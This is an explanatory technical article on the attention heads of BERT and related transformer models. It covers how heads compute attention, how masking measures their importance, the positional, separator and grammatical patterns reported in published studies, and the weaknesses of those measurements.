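# Attention heads in BERT: what they do, which ones matter, and how sparse their attention is

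## How BERT's attention heads work and what it means for one to matter

BERT is a neural network for processing text that researchers at Google released in 2018. It turns each word or piece of a word in a passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A small classifier can then use these vectors to answer a question about the passage, such as whether a film review is favourable. Each vector depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets a different vector beside "river" than beside "loan". Attention heads are the parts of the network that carry information from one word to another. The base-sized model has 144 of them, and since 2019 researchers have tried to work out what each one attends to, how much it contributes and whether the model works as well without it.

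*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) splits text into tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 30,000 words and word fragments. Each token starts out as a vector of 768 numbers, the sum of three learned vectors for the token itself, its position and its segment. Two special tokens are added to the text. [CLS] opens every input and [SEP] closes each segment, so a question and a passage go in as [CLS], question, [SEP], passage, [SEP]. The vectors then pass through twelve layers of identical design, each of which updates all of them. At every layer a token can draw on tokens to its left and right, whereas in a GPT model it can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Models like BERT are called encoders, and GPT models are called decoders.

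BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, using two tasks at once, neither of which needs grammar labels. In masked language modelling, the model predicts the original tokens at a random 15% of positions. A mask token replaces 80% of these tokens, a random token replaces 10%, and the other 10% stay unchanged. (Masking a head, discussed below, is a different operation.) In next-sentence prediction, the model predicts whether the second segment followed the first in the source text, which is true half the time. It makes this prediction from the final vector of [CLS], so that vector has to carry information about the whole input.

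Fine-tuning adapts the pre-trained network to one task. Devlin and colleagues add a single output layer, usually on top of the [CLS] vector, and train all the weights further on labelled examples, which takes at most an hour on one of Google's TPU machines. Decoders have developed faster since then, but Park, Lee and Kang (2026), in *UltraBERT*, note that much text retrieval and quality filtering of training data still relies on encoders, because they take little compute to run. *NeoMME* (2026) cites a matched comparison in which encoders did better at classification and retrieval, and decoders did better at generating text.

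### One head, step by step

The design of the heads comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who built the first transformer, the family of networks to which BERT and GPT both belong. Write xᵢ for the vector of token i as it enters a layer. A head holds three matrices, Wq, Wk and Wv, each of which turns a vector of 768 numbers into one of 64. They give every token a query, a key and a value (leaving out small constant terms):

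qᵢ = xᵢWq,  kᵢ = xᵢWk,  vᵢ = xᵢWv

To update token i, the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token j, itself included, and divides by the square root of 64, which is 8:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / 8

The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ)

The head then adds up the value vectors in those proportions, and a fourth matrix, Wo, the output projection, expands the result from 64 numbers back to 768:

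headᵢ = (Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ) Wo

For example, in "the cat slept", ignoring special tokens, a head might compute scores for "slept" of 2 for "cat", 1 for "slept" and 0 for "the". The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives attention weights of about 0.67 for "cat", 0.24 for "slept" and 0.09 for "the". To produce its output for "slept", the head multiplies each token's value vector by its weight, adds the results and applies the output projection.

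The division by 8 helps keep the softmax from saturating, which means putting nearly all the attention on one token. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries of a query and a key are independent with variance 1, their dot product has a variance equal to their length, here 64, so its typical size is about 8. Without the division, the scores in the example would be 16, 8 and 0, and "cat" would get 99.97% of the attention. A softmax this saturated hardly responds to small changes in its inputs, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this would slow training.

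### From one head to a layer

A layer of BERT-base runs twelve heads side by side, each with its own matrices. The usual description has the layer string the twelve 64-number results together into one vector of 768 and multiply that by one large output matrix, 768 by 768. This sounds as if the heads were inseparable after that point. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, show why they are not. Cut the large matrix into twelve blocks of 64 rows, one for each head. Each head's result r then meets only its own block:

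[r¹, r², …, r¹²] W = r¹Wo¹ + r²Wo² + … + r¹²Wo¹²

So the output of the layer's attention is a plain sum with one term per head, and taking a head out means dropping its term. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, write this with a switch ξ for each head:

attention output = Σₕ ξₕ headₕ

When every ξ is 1, this is the ordinary model. Setting one ξ to 0 masks the corresponding head and leaves all the other weights unchanged.

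This is easy to get wrong in code. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, examined an existing program that zeroed a head-sized slice of the output after the projection. By then each of the 768 numbers contains contributions from all twelve heads, so the program removed part of every head's contribution. Huang compared this faulty method with the correct one on GPT-2 small, a decoder that also has 12 layers of 12 heads. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had no heads in common.

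The sum over heads does not replace the token's old vector. The layer adds the two together (the residual connection) and normalises the total:

x ← LayerNorm(x + Σₕ headₕ)

A feed-forward block then expands each token's vector from 768 to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function, shrinks the result back to 768 and, like the attention block, adds it to the existing vector. It processes each token separately, so tokens can affect one another only through the attention heads. Masking one head leaves each token with its own vector and the contributions of the other eleven heads in that layer. Later layers then receive slightly different input, so their heads may attend to different tokens. The measured effect of masking a head includes these changes in later layers.

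BERT-base's 144 attention heads hold about a quarter of its 110 million parameters. Each head has four matrices of 768 by 64 numbers, or 196,608 weights, for a total of 28.3 million across all heads. The feed-forward blocks hold twice as many, and most of the remainder is the table of starting vectors for the vocabulary. Michel and colleagues put attention's share at roughly one third, which fits these counts if you leave out that table.

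Researchers refer to heads by layer and number. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019), 8-10 means head 10 of layer 8. Some programs count from zero, as in Huang's results for GPT-2, where "Layer 11" is the last layer. A head's number within its layer has no meaning, because the heads' contributions are added together and their order doesn't affect the sum. There is also no reason to expect head 8-10 to do the same thing in a BERT trained from a different random start. A fine-tuned BERT inherits its heads from the pre-trained one, but fine-tuning changes their weights.

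### Where a head attends, how much it passes on, what changes without it

Claims that a head "matters" can rest on three kinds of measurement, and they need not agree.

A head's attention map shows where it attends. For a passage of 128 tokens, each map has 16,384 weights and the 144 heads together produce 2.4 million, so any study has to summarise them. One common summary is a head's confidence, which is the largest attention weight for each token, averaged over all tokens. In the example above, "slept" would contribute 0.67 to that average.

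An attention weight is only a multiplier, however, and what the head adds to a token also depends on the vector that it multiplies. Elhage and colleagues make the point structurally: the query and key matrices determine which tokens a head draws from, while the value and output matrices determine what it carries over, and the two pairs are separate. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, turned this into a measurement. They rewrite the head's output as

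headᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ),  where f(x) = (xWv)Wo

and take the length of each term, αᵢⱼ‖f(xⱼ)‖, as the amount that token j contributes. Suppose that in "the cat slept" the transformed vectors have lengths 1 for "cat", 4 for "slept" and 2 for "the". The contributions to "slept" are then about 0.67, 0.98 and 0.18. "Cat" has by far the largest weight, and yet the head adds more from "slept". In BERT-base, on 992 passages from Wikipedia, Kobayashi and colleagues found that these lengths typically vary by about 22% around a head's own average. For ordinary words that is a modest correction. It is a large one for [SEP], where high weights tend to go with short vectors.

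To find out what changes without a head, researchers mask it, run the model again and compare the results. This is the most direct of the three kinds of evidence, but the answer depends on what one compares. Huang tested GPT-2 small on copying the last word of a repeated four-word sequence, a task on which it scored 99.5%. Masking one of the five most important heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. A loss of that size doesn't affect accuracy if the right word is still the most probable. Huang also cautions that masking sets the head's output to exactly zero, which never occurred in training, and that this may cause some of the damage.

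Researchers usually judge BERT by its accuracy on GLUE, a collection of nine English tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing datasets. Five of these tasks recur in the research on heads. The table gives the test scores that Devlin and colleagues obtained with BERT-base, alongside the scores a model would get by always giving the same answer.

| Task | What the model has to decide | Training examples | BERT-base | Constant answer |
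|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Does one sentence entail another, contradict it, or neither? | 393,000 | 84.6 | about 33 |
| QNLI | Does a sentence contain the answer to a question? | 105,000 | 90.5 | about 50 |
| SST-2 | Is a sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 67,000 | 93.5 | about 50 |
| MRPC | Do two sentences from the news mean the same? | 3,700 | 88.9 (F1) | about 81 (F1) |
| RTE | Does one sentence entail another? | 2,500 | 66.4 | about 50 |

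The last column helps in judging claims that BERT "retains 90% of its performance" with half its heads removed. F1 is an average of precision and recall, and because 68% of the MRPC pairs are paraphrases, a model that always answers "yes" reaches an F1 of about 81, more than 90% of BERT's score. On RTE, BERT beats guessing by only about 16 points. MNLI has the most data and the widest margin over guessing, so it is a more reliable test of a single head's effect. Its test data have two parts, "matched", with the same kinds of text as the training set, and "mismatched", with other kinds; the table shows the matched score.

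Some of the best-known results about attention heads come from translation models rather than BERT. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) studied transformers that translate English into Russian, German and French. Each model has an encoder, which processes the English sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. The encoder has 6 layers of 8 heads, 48 in all. Translation quality is measured with BLEU, which scores the overlap between the model's translation and a human one. The encoder heads use the same formulas as BERT's, but they were trained for translation, their input has an end-of-sentence token in place of [CLS] and [SEP], and their results pass through a decoder before the model produces its output. A finding about these heads is therefore at most a reason to look for the same thing in BERT.

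In the translation models, too, a head's confidence doesn't always match its contribution to the output. Voita and colleagues estimated each head's contribution by relevance propagation, which divides a prediction's score among the parts of the network that produced it. Confident heads usually had high relevance, but the most relevant head in the first layer had low confidence because it spread its attention. In BERT, by contrast, some heads put most of their weight on [SEP], yet changing that weight hardly affects the output, according to a gradient measure that Clark and colleagues applied.

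*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, concludes from a series of mismatches between attention weights and importance that the weights alone are too weak a guide and that only removal can test importance. Some of its evidence comes from Serrano and Smith's 2019 experiments, which removed single tokens from the reach of an attention layer rather than removing heads, and used models other than BERT. The conclusion still holds for heads, because a large weight can multiply a short vector and so add little to the head's output.

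Testing heads by removing them one at a time can also be misleading. If two heads carry the same information, masking either one may change nothing, so both will seem dispensable. Michel and colleagues therefore describe a head as redundant "given the rest of the model" when removing it does not hurt performance.

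## Heads that attend by position or to separators

Researchers can find the simplest patterns in BERT's attention maps using only each token's position and whether it is a special token. Clark and colleagues ran BERT-base on 1,000 random segments of Wikipedia, each holding two consecutive paragraphs and at most 128 tokens, and measured how much attention each head gave to the previous, current and next tokens. Most heads gave little to the current token. Four heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, gave more than half their attention to the previous token on average. Five others gave more than half to the next token, with two in layer 2 and one each in layers 1, 3 and 6.

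The attention formula does not give neighbouring tokens extra weight, so a head can reliably pick them out only by using the position vectors that BERT adds to every token's embedding before the first layer.

Voita and colleagues found similar heads in the encoders of their translation models, using a different test. They call a head positional if its largest attention weight falls on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice, that position was the previous or next token. The size of that weight doesn't affect the result, so a head that gave 30% to the previous token and less to every other token would pass, even though it would fall short of the 50% threshold that Clark and colleagues used. This makes little difference for the translation models, because the largest weight averaged more than 80% in every positional head, for every target language. Most of these heads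 also ranked among the most relevant to the translation.

The nine heads in BERT-base are only 6% of its 144. Far more of the model's attention goes to special tokens. In layers 6 to 10, over half of the attention goes to [SEP], although only about one token in 64 is a [SEP]. The favoured token is [CLS] in the early layers, [SEP] in the middle ones, and a full stop or comma near the end. *What are you sinking?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2025) reports the same early shift from the start token to the end token in BERT-base, and a later one in XLM-RoBERTa-large, a multilingual encoder.

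### Similar heads within a layer

Clark and colleagues also asked whether heads in the same layer resemble one another. For any one token, two heads give two lists of attention weights, P and Q, each summing to 1. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both lists with their average, M:

M = (P + Q) / 2

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σⱼ Pⱼ ln(Pⱼ / Mⱼ) + ½ Σⱼ Qⱼ ln(Qⱼ / Mⱼ)

The divergence is 0 if the lists are identical and ln 2, about 0.69, if the two heads attend to entirely different tokens. If one head puts all its weight on the previous token and the other splits its weight equally between the previous and the next, the divergence is about 0.22. The distance between the two heads is the sum of the divergences for every token in the data.

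Clark and colleagues then plotted the 144 heads in two dimensions so that the spacing between points matched these distances as closely as possible. Heads from the same layer were often close together. This surprised them because earlier work had found that encouraging heads to differ improves translation models. They suggested that attention dropout, which randomly sets some attention weights to zero during training, might lead BERT to learn nearly identical heads, but they did not test this.

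The measure compares only where heads attend, not what they pass on. If two heads each give 90% of their attention to [SEP] and the remaining 10% to entirely different words, their divergence is 0.07, a tenth of the maximum. Some of the similarity between heads in the middle layers therefore probably comes from their shared attention to [SEP].

### Five kinds of attention map

In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) visually inspected attention maps from pre-trained and fine-tuned versions of BERT-base. Each row of a map is a token the head is updating, each column is a token it can attend to, and darker cells stand for larger weights. They settled on five classes of map.

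| Class | What the picture shows | Where the attention goes |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical | Dark columns | Mainly [CLS] and [SEP], from every token |
| Diagonal | A dark line beside the main diagonal | The previous or next token |
| Vertical and diagonal | Both of these | Special tokens and neighbours |
| Block | Dark squares | Tokens in the same sentence, when the input has two |
| Heterogeneous | No fixed shape | Varies with the input |

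*The geometry of BERT* (Bonino, Ghione and Cirrincione, 2025) works out how each shape affects the head's output in idealised maps. A single vertical line gives every token the value vector of the token under the line. A line just off the diagonal gives each token its neighbour's vector, and a block gives it the average over the block. Real maps usually mix several shapes, and their effects add because the head's output is a weighted sum. Bonino and colleagues saw such mixtures in a BERT-base they had fine-tuned to distinguish SARS-CoV-2 variants by their RNA. They illustrate the shapes with single maps and do not report how common each one is.

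To estimate how common the five classes are, Kovaleva and colleagues hand-labelled about 400 maps from fine-tuned models run on random inputs. They used these to train a convolutional network, a type suited to images, which reached an F1 of 0.86 on the labelled maps. They then used it to classify maps from up to 1,000 validation examples for each of seven GLUE tasks. The share of maps it classed as heterogeneous ranged from 32% on MRPC to 61% on QQP, where the model decides whether two Quora questions mean the same thing.

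Kovaleva and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound on the share of heads that might capture interesting linguistic structure. A head that links verbs to their objects would produce irregular maps, because the distance between verb and object changes from sentence to sentence, but so would a head whose attention varied for no linguistic reason. The classifier can't distinguish the two because its input is the map without the words. The percentages are also shares of maps, not heads, and one head may produce maps of different classes on different inputs.

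The bound applies only to structure beyond adjacency and separators. In English, a subject is often right next to its verb, so a head that attends to neighbouring words will often link the two. Kovaleva and colleagues searched for heads that connect verbs with subjects or nouns with pronouns, and the candidates they found had diagonal attention maps. A diagonal map can therefore contain grammatical links, but its shape alone doesn't show whether the head responds to grammar or to position.

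In the vertical class, they expected some of the dark columns to fall on nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects or negation words. They checked for each of these, but almost all the columns fell on [CLS] and [SEP].

In the translation models, by contrast, one head does give its largest weights to particular ordinary words, the rarest in the sentence. Voita and colleagues trained four models, three on WMT, a standard collection of translation data, and one on film subtitles. In each of them, the most relevant head in the first layer, the unconfident one described earlier, behaved this way. In the subtitle model, when a sentence's rarest token was outside the 500 most frequent, the head picked out that token 66% of the time and one of the two rarest 83% of the time. Subtitle sentences average 8 tokens, so a random choice would hit one of the two rarest about a quarter of the time. On WMT,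 where sentences average 24 tokens, the head still picked out one of the two rarest more than half the time. Kovaleva and colleagues did not sort BERT's tokens by frequency, so we can't tell from their test whether BERT has a head like this.

### Heads with several roles

Putting every map into one class hides how often a head does two things at once. Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, therefore tested each role separately. They pre-trained their own BERT-base, fine-tuned it on QNLI, QQP, MRPC and SST-2, and scored every head on 1,000 inputs per task. For each role they defined a set of target tokens: the special tokens for a delimiter head, or the token itself and two on either side for a local head. The score compares the average attention per target token with the average over all n tokens of the input:

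score = (attention to the targets / number of targets) / (1 / n)

Pande and colleagues assigned a head each role for which its mean score was significantly above 3, compared with a score of 1 for a head that spreads its attention evenly. A head could have several roles or none. Averaged over the four tasks, 73% of heads were delimiter heads and 9% had no role. Of the heads that followed a grammatical relation, 71% were also local heads.

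A head can score 3 with well under half of its attention. In a 50-token sentence pair with three special tokens, a delimiter head needs to give those three only 18% of its attention, and a local head needs to give 30% to five tokens. The 73% therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of BERT's heads mostly attend to separators, and counts based on either threshold aren't comparable with counts of heads that give over half their attention to a single neighbour. The overlap between local and grammatical heads is better supported, because the two scores also correlate across heads when no threshold is applied, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.85 depending on the task.

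### What fine-tuning changes

Most of these patterns come from pre-training and survive fine-tuning. Kovaleva and colleagues ran the same inputs through BERT-base before and after fine-tuning and computed the cosine similarity between the flattened attention maps. The last two layers changed most on all seven tasks except QQP. Some heads came to attend more to nouns, direct objects or negation words, depending on the task, but these weights remained negligible compared with those on [CLS] and [SEP].

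Pande and colleagues found that after fine-tuning, attention in the last four layers shifted from [SEP] to other tokens in the same sentence, while attention to [CLS] stayed about the same. The first eight layers hardly changed. *Attention on Multiword Expressions* (2025) found a similar pattern in Russian, where fine-tuning BERT-based models mostly reduced attention to idioms and similar fixed expressions, especially in the higher layers.

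Kovaleva and colleagues' comparison of attention maps before and after fine-tuning supports the conclusion that the positional and separator patterns of the lower layers are largely the same whatever the task. They also concluded that the last two layers encode the task-specific features behind the gain in accuracy, which averaged 35.9 points, but the comparison doesn't establish this. Small changes to the weights in lower layers can add up to large differences in the attention maps at the top. The maps also leave out the feed-forward blocks, which fine-tuning changes too.

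### Removing a whole class of heads

In *How Far Does BERT Look At*, Guan, Leng and colleagues (2020) grouped heads without using hand-labelled attention maps, then tested how much the model depends on each group. They used BERT-large, which has 384 heads (24 layers of 16), fine-tuned on SQuAD, a dataset of questions to be answered from a passage. For each head, they averaged 21 numbers over 1,000 inputs. Four measure attention to [CLS], [SEP], commas and full stops, one measures attention to the token itself, and sixteen measure attention to tokens at increasing distances.

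The k-means algorithm, which groups items with similar numbers, then sorted the heads into four classes. Dense heads spread their attention widely and are mostly in the early layers. Vertical heads attend to special tokens and punctuation and are mostly in the higher layers. A mixed class, both dense and vertical, is the most common in the middle layers, and diagonal heads occur in almost every layer. "Diagonal" here means short-range attention, a looser meaning than in the other studies. Each distance band covers a sixteenth of the input, so in an input of 320 tokens the nearest band reaches 20 tokens to either side. A diagonal head therefore doesn't necessarily attend to the very next token.

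Guan and colleagues masked one class at a time, without further training, and measured accuracy on SQuAD. They also replaced the attention weights of a class with equal weights for all tokens. The intact model scored 82.85%.

| Class | Heads | Accuracy with the class masked | Points lost | Accuracy with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 102 | 4.59 | 78.3 | 1.27 |
| Dense and vertical | 131 | 73.33 | 9.5 | 9.13 |
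| Dense | 100 | 79.92 | 2.9 | 74.68 |
| Vertical | 51 | 81.42 | 1.4 | 53.17 |

The head counts are calculated from the published shares. The published share for diagonal heads is 25.56%, but with that figure the four shares add up to only 99%. The other three match exactly 100, 131 and 51 heads, which leaves 102 diagonal heads, or 26.56%.

Masking the diagonal heads left the model unable to answer questions, while masking the vertical heads lowered its score by less than 1.5 points. There are twice as many diagonal heads as vertical ones, so the dense class, which is almost the same size as the diagonal class, is a better comparison. Masking the dense heads lowered the score by only 2.9 points, so the number of heads alone can't explain the gap. Depth may explain part of it, because the diagonal heads are spread over nearly every layer, while the dense and vertical classes are each concentrated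 in one part of the network. Guan and colleagues did not mask random sets of heads with the same spread over layers, which would have shown how much the spread matters.

Vertical heads also matter more than the effect of masking them alone suggests. Masking the vertical and mixed heads together lowered performance by 26.0 points, while the losses from masking each class separately add up to 10.9. The mixed heads seem to provide some of what the vertical heads contribute, so that part of the loss appears only when both are masked.

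Giving a head equal attention weights did more damage than masking it in every class, and the difference was largest for the mixed and vertical heads. A likely reason is that a head attending mostly to [SEP] adds little, at least in BERT-base. With equal weights, the same head adds an average of the whole input to every token. Experiments that "disable" heads by equalizing their weights therefore measure something different from experiments that mask them.

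In a further test, Guan and colleagues cut only some of the connections. Accuracy fell to 17% when diagonal heads could not attend within a sentence, but stayed at 82% when they could not attend across sentences. Attention across sentences depended more on heads in the mixed class. The model reached 76% when only those heads could attend across sentences, compared with 10% when only the diagonal heads could.

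*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same vertical and diagonal lines in the attention maps of large language models, sometimes combined in one head. The closest recent parallel to BERT is ESM-3, an encoder that learned to predict masked amino acids in proteins much as BERT predicts masked words. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) hid one amino acid in a segment that occurs twice in a protein and estimated which heads affected the prediction. They found that 149 of the model's 1,152 heads consistently mattered.

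Pomerants and colleagues grouped these 149 heads with k-means. Ninety-nine, spread over all layers, attended to tokens a fixed distance away. Another 43 attended mainly to particular amino acids, which produces vertical lines in the attention maps, and the remaining seven attended to the matching position in the other copy of the segment. Positional heads are therefore useful even when the input has no sentences. The clustering covered only the heads that mattered for the task, so positional heads may be just as common among the other 1,003.

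## Heads that follow grammar and coreference

Many of BERT's heads link neighbouring words, and in English neighbouring words are often grammatically related. To test whether a head follows grammar or only position, researchers run BERT on sentences whose grammar is known. They check whether the head finds a word's grammatical partner more often than a simple rule based on distance does.

The known grammar is usually described by dependency relations. Every word in a sentence except one depends on another word, its governor, and each link has a label. (Linguists often call the governor the "head", which is unrelated to attention heads.) In "The committee rejected the new proposal", the verb "rejected" depends on no other word. "Committee" depends on the verb as its subject, and "proposal" depends on it as its direct object. Each "the" depends on its noun as a determiner, and "new" depends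 on "proposal" as an adjectival modifier.

### Using a head as a parser

Clark and colleagues treated each of BERT-base's 144 heads as a ready-made classifier. A head's prediction for each word is the other word that gets the most attention, excluding [CLS] and [SEP]. For the roughly 8% of words in their data that BERT splits into several tokens, they added up the attention to those tokens and averaged the attention from them. They scored every head in both directions, dependent to governor and governor to dependent, on Wall Street Journal articles from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed text.

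Suppose a head, when updating "proposal" in the sentence above, gives 0.55 of its attention to [SEP], 0.25 to "rejected", 0.12 to "new", 0.05 to the second "the" and 0.03 to the rest. Excluding [SEP], the largest weight is on "rejected", the governor of "proposal". The head therefore gets this direct object right, even though it gave the verb only a quarter of its attention.

The rule used for comparison always picks the word at a fixed distance, whichever distance works best for that relation. For direct objects, it picks the word two to the left, which is correct in "rejected the proposal" but gives "the" in "rejected the new proposal". For determiners, it picks the next word, which is correct in "The committee" but gives "new" in "the new proposal". In the newspaper text, it finds the governor of 51.7% of determiners.

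| Relation | Example (dependent → governor) | Best head | Accuracy (%) | Fixed distance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | the → proposal | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object | proposal → rejected | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary | was → rejected | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Possessive | its → proposal | 7-6 | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Object of a preposition | report → in ("in the report") | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
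| Adjectival modifier | new → proposal | 4-10 | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Noun modifier | budget → proposal | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Preposition | on → report ("report on") | 7-4 | 66.7 | 61.8 |
| Subject | committee → rejected | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Clausal complement | failed → said ("said it failed") | 8-1 | 48.8 | 12.4 |
| All relations | | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

A head's lead over the best fixed distance matters more than its accuracy. Head 4-10 finds the governor of a noun modifier 70.4% of the time, but always choosing the next word does just as well. Head 8-10 finds the verb for a direct object more than twice as often as the best fixed distance. For subjects, the lead is only 13 points, which is surprisingly small for such a basic relation. In every row except the object of a preposition, the best head attends from the dependent to its governor. Clark and colleagues suggest that this direction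 is easier because a word has only one governor but may have several dependents.

No single head does well across all relations. The last row gives the unlabelled attachment score, which is the share of all words for which a head finds the right governor, whatever the label. The best head scores 34.5%, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word.

### Coreference

Two expressions corefer when they stand for the same person or thing, as "the committee" and "it" might. They are usually further apart than a word and its governor, so a head that attends to neighbouring words would rarely link them. Clark and colleagues used CoNLL-2012, a dataset with coreference marked, and cut each document to 128 tokens. They counted a head as correct when the main word of an expression attended most to the main word of an earlier expression for the same thing.

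Head 5-4 picked the correct earlier expression 65% of the time. Choosing the nearest earlier expression is right 27% of the time, and choosing the nearest one with the same main word is right 52% of the time. A rule-based system reached 69% by looking first for an identical phrase, then for the same main word, then for agreement in number, gender and person, and finally taking the nearest expression. The head came closest to this system on phrases built around common nouns (58% against 60%), perhaps because it can link synonyms, and was further behind on pronouns (64% against 70%). A neural network trained for coreference reached 83%, though on uncut documents.

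*LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) describes BERT's syntactic and coreference heads as "near-discrete", meaning that they pick out one word almost as a rule would. Examples of their attention maps show such sharp links, but the accuracy figures can't confirm the description because the test checks only which word receives the most attention and ignores how much it receives.

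### Combining heads

If different heads specialise in different relations, a parser that combines them should do much better than any one of them. Clark and colleagues trained two small classifiers, or probes, to find each word's governor from the attention maps, leaving BERT unchanged. The first gives each head k two fixed weights, one for each direction of attention. The probability that word i governs word j is

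p(i | j) ∝ exp( Σₖ (wₖ αᵏᵢⱼ + uₖ αᵏⱼᵢ) )

where αᵏᵢⱼ is the attention from i to j in head k. With 144 heads, the probe has only 288 weights to learn, and it attached 61% of words correctly. The second probe lets the weights depend on the two words, which it receives as GloVe vectors, a set of ready-made word vectors that don't vary with context. For "the" and "proposal" it could rely mostly on head 8-11, the determiner specialist. This probe reached 77%.

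A probe trained on parsed sentences might learn to parse from the words alone, so the 77% should be compared with controls. A small network given the GloVe vectors and the distance between the words, but no attention maps, reached 58%. The second probe reached only 30% when its attention maps came from a BERT with trained word and position vectors but random weights everywhere else. The trained model's attention maps therefore contain a good deal of grammatical information that is not in the words and their distances.

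In *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020) combined heads without training a classifier. They noticed that one head often covers only part of a relation. In BERT-base, one head linked adjectives to nouns up to two words away, and another linked them over longer distances, as in "a stable, green economy". Averaging the attention of up to four heads raised accuracy on subjects from 62.7% to 76.0%. Trees built from 48 heads attached 52.0% of words correctly, compared with 37.2% for the best single head and 35.5% for a chain in which each word depends on the next.

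### Larger models and translation models

In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) ran nearly the same test on BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, which has the same design but was trained for longer on more text. Each model has 384 heads. The researchers ignored the direction of each link, which makes the test slightly easier, and added a BERT-large with random weights as a control.

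| Relation | BERT-large (uncased) | RoBERTa-large | Fixed distance | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 96.3 | 74.4 | 56.7 | 12.6 |
| Direct object | 86.4 | 69.3 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
| Adjectival modifier | 84.0 | 79.3 | 78.7 | 11.1 |
| Subject | 60.7 | 50.2 | 40.4 | 16.8 |

The results for BERT-large are close to those for BERT-base, with the same strong and weak relations. Htut and colleagues then extracted whole sentence trees from single heads, using an algorithm that connects all the words through the links with the greatest total attention. Even though they gave the algorithm the true root, the trees were not much better than chaining each word to the next. RoBERTa's lower scores in the table may also reflect the method, since RoBERTa did best on direct objects, adjectival modifiers and subjects when the links were taken from the trees.

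Fine-tuning had little effect on the scores. Training BERT-large on CoLA, a GLUE task about whether sentences are grammatical, left them roughly unchanged. Training it on MNLI raised accuracy on adverbial clauses from 26.6% to 34.5%, and on clauses that serve as subjects from 48.1% to 63.0%. The second gain may be only four more correct answers, because all the published scores for that relation are consistent with a sample of 27 examples.

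Similar heads appear in translation models. Voita and colleagues called an encoder head syntactic if its accuracy on a relation was at least 10% higher than that of always choosing the word at the best fixed distance. In their English–Russian model trained on WMT data, the best head for direct objects linked the verb to its object 78% of the time, against 41% for the fixed distance. In the model trained on film subtitles, the figures were 61% and 46%, but accuracy from object to verb reached 84%. An automatic parser supplied the correct answers, so some of the heads' apparent errors may be parser errors.

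The best head for linking verbs to their subjects scored 45% in the WMT model and 77% in the subtitle model. Voita and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from grammatical person. About 53% of the subjects in subtitles are first or second person, such as "I" and "you", compared with 9% in WMT, so a translator has to attend to the subject more often to choose the right verb form. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, the training task affects which relations the heads learn.

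### Selection, word order and the rest of the map

Each figure for a single head is the best of 288 candidates, because Clark and colleagues could choose among 144 heads in two directions for every relation. The best of so many scores tends to be partly luck. If every candidate had a true accuracy of 50%, with independent errors, each score measured on 1,000 examples would typically be off by about 1.6 points, and the best would be about 54.5%. Luck on this scale could produce the 0.2-point lead for noun modifiers and much of the 4.9-point lead for prepositions, but not the 47-point lead of head 8-10.

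A better safeguard is to choose the heads on one set of sentences and score them on another. Limisiewicz and colleagues chose BERT-base's heads on 1,000 sentences from the European Parliament and tested them on separate news and Wikipedia text. The best head for direct objects scored 84.9%, against 39.2% for a fixed distance, and the best for determiners scored 95.2%, against 56.5%. However, they first adjusted the annotation to suit BERT, for instance by making "is" the root of "cat is an animal". Without these adjustments, the score for subjects using four heads falls from 76.0% to 70.1%.

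Testing on new text rules out luck as the reason for a head's accuracy, but the head may still follow a simpler rule that resembles grammar. A head that attended to the nearest noun on the right would find the governor of "the" in "the new proposal" without analyzing the sentence. It would fail only on phrases such as "the budget proposal", where the nearest noun is not the governor. Comparison with a fixed-distance baseline is too crude to expose such a head, and most of the heads that follow a grammatical relation in BERT also attend mainly to nearby words.

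Languages with different word order provide a harder test. In *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) examined multilingual BERT, a model with 144 heads trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. English subjects usually come just before the verb, but Hindi verbs come last, so the object and its modifiers often separate the subject from the verb. Head 3-9 still linked subjects and verbs with 60% accuracy in English and 52% in Hindi. Always choosing the word at the best fixed distance was 39% accurate in English and only 10% in Hindi, so position explains very little of the Hindi result.

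For whole trees, the results across 18 languages resemble those for English. In every language, the best single head beat a baseline that links each word to its neighbours, by 13 points in German and Czech but by only one in French, Italian and Chinese. When Ravishankar and colleagues fine-tuned the model to parse, the best head's score for English rose from 47% to 71%. A single head can therefore represent most of a sentence's tree if the model is trained to parse, but ordinary pre-training evidently does not produce such a head.

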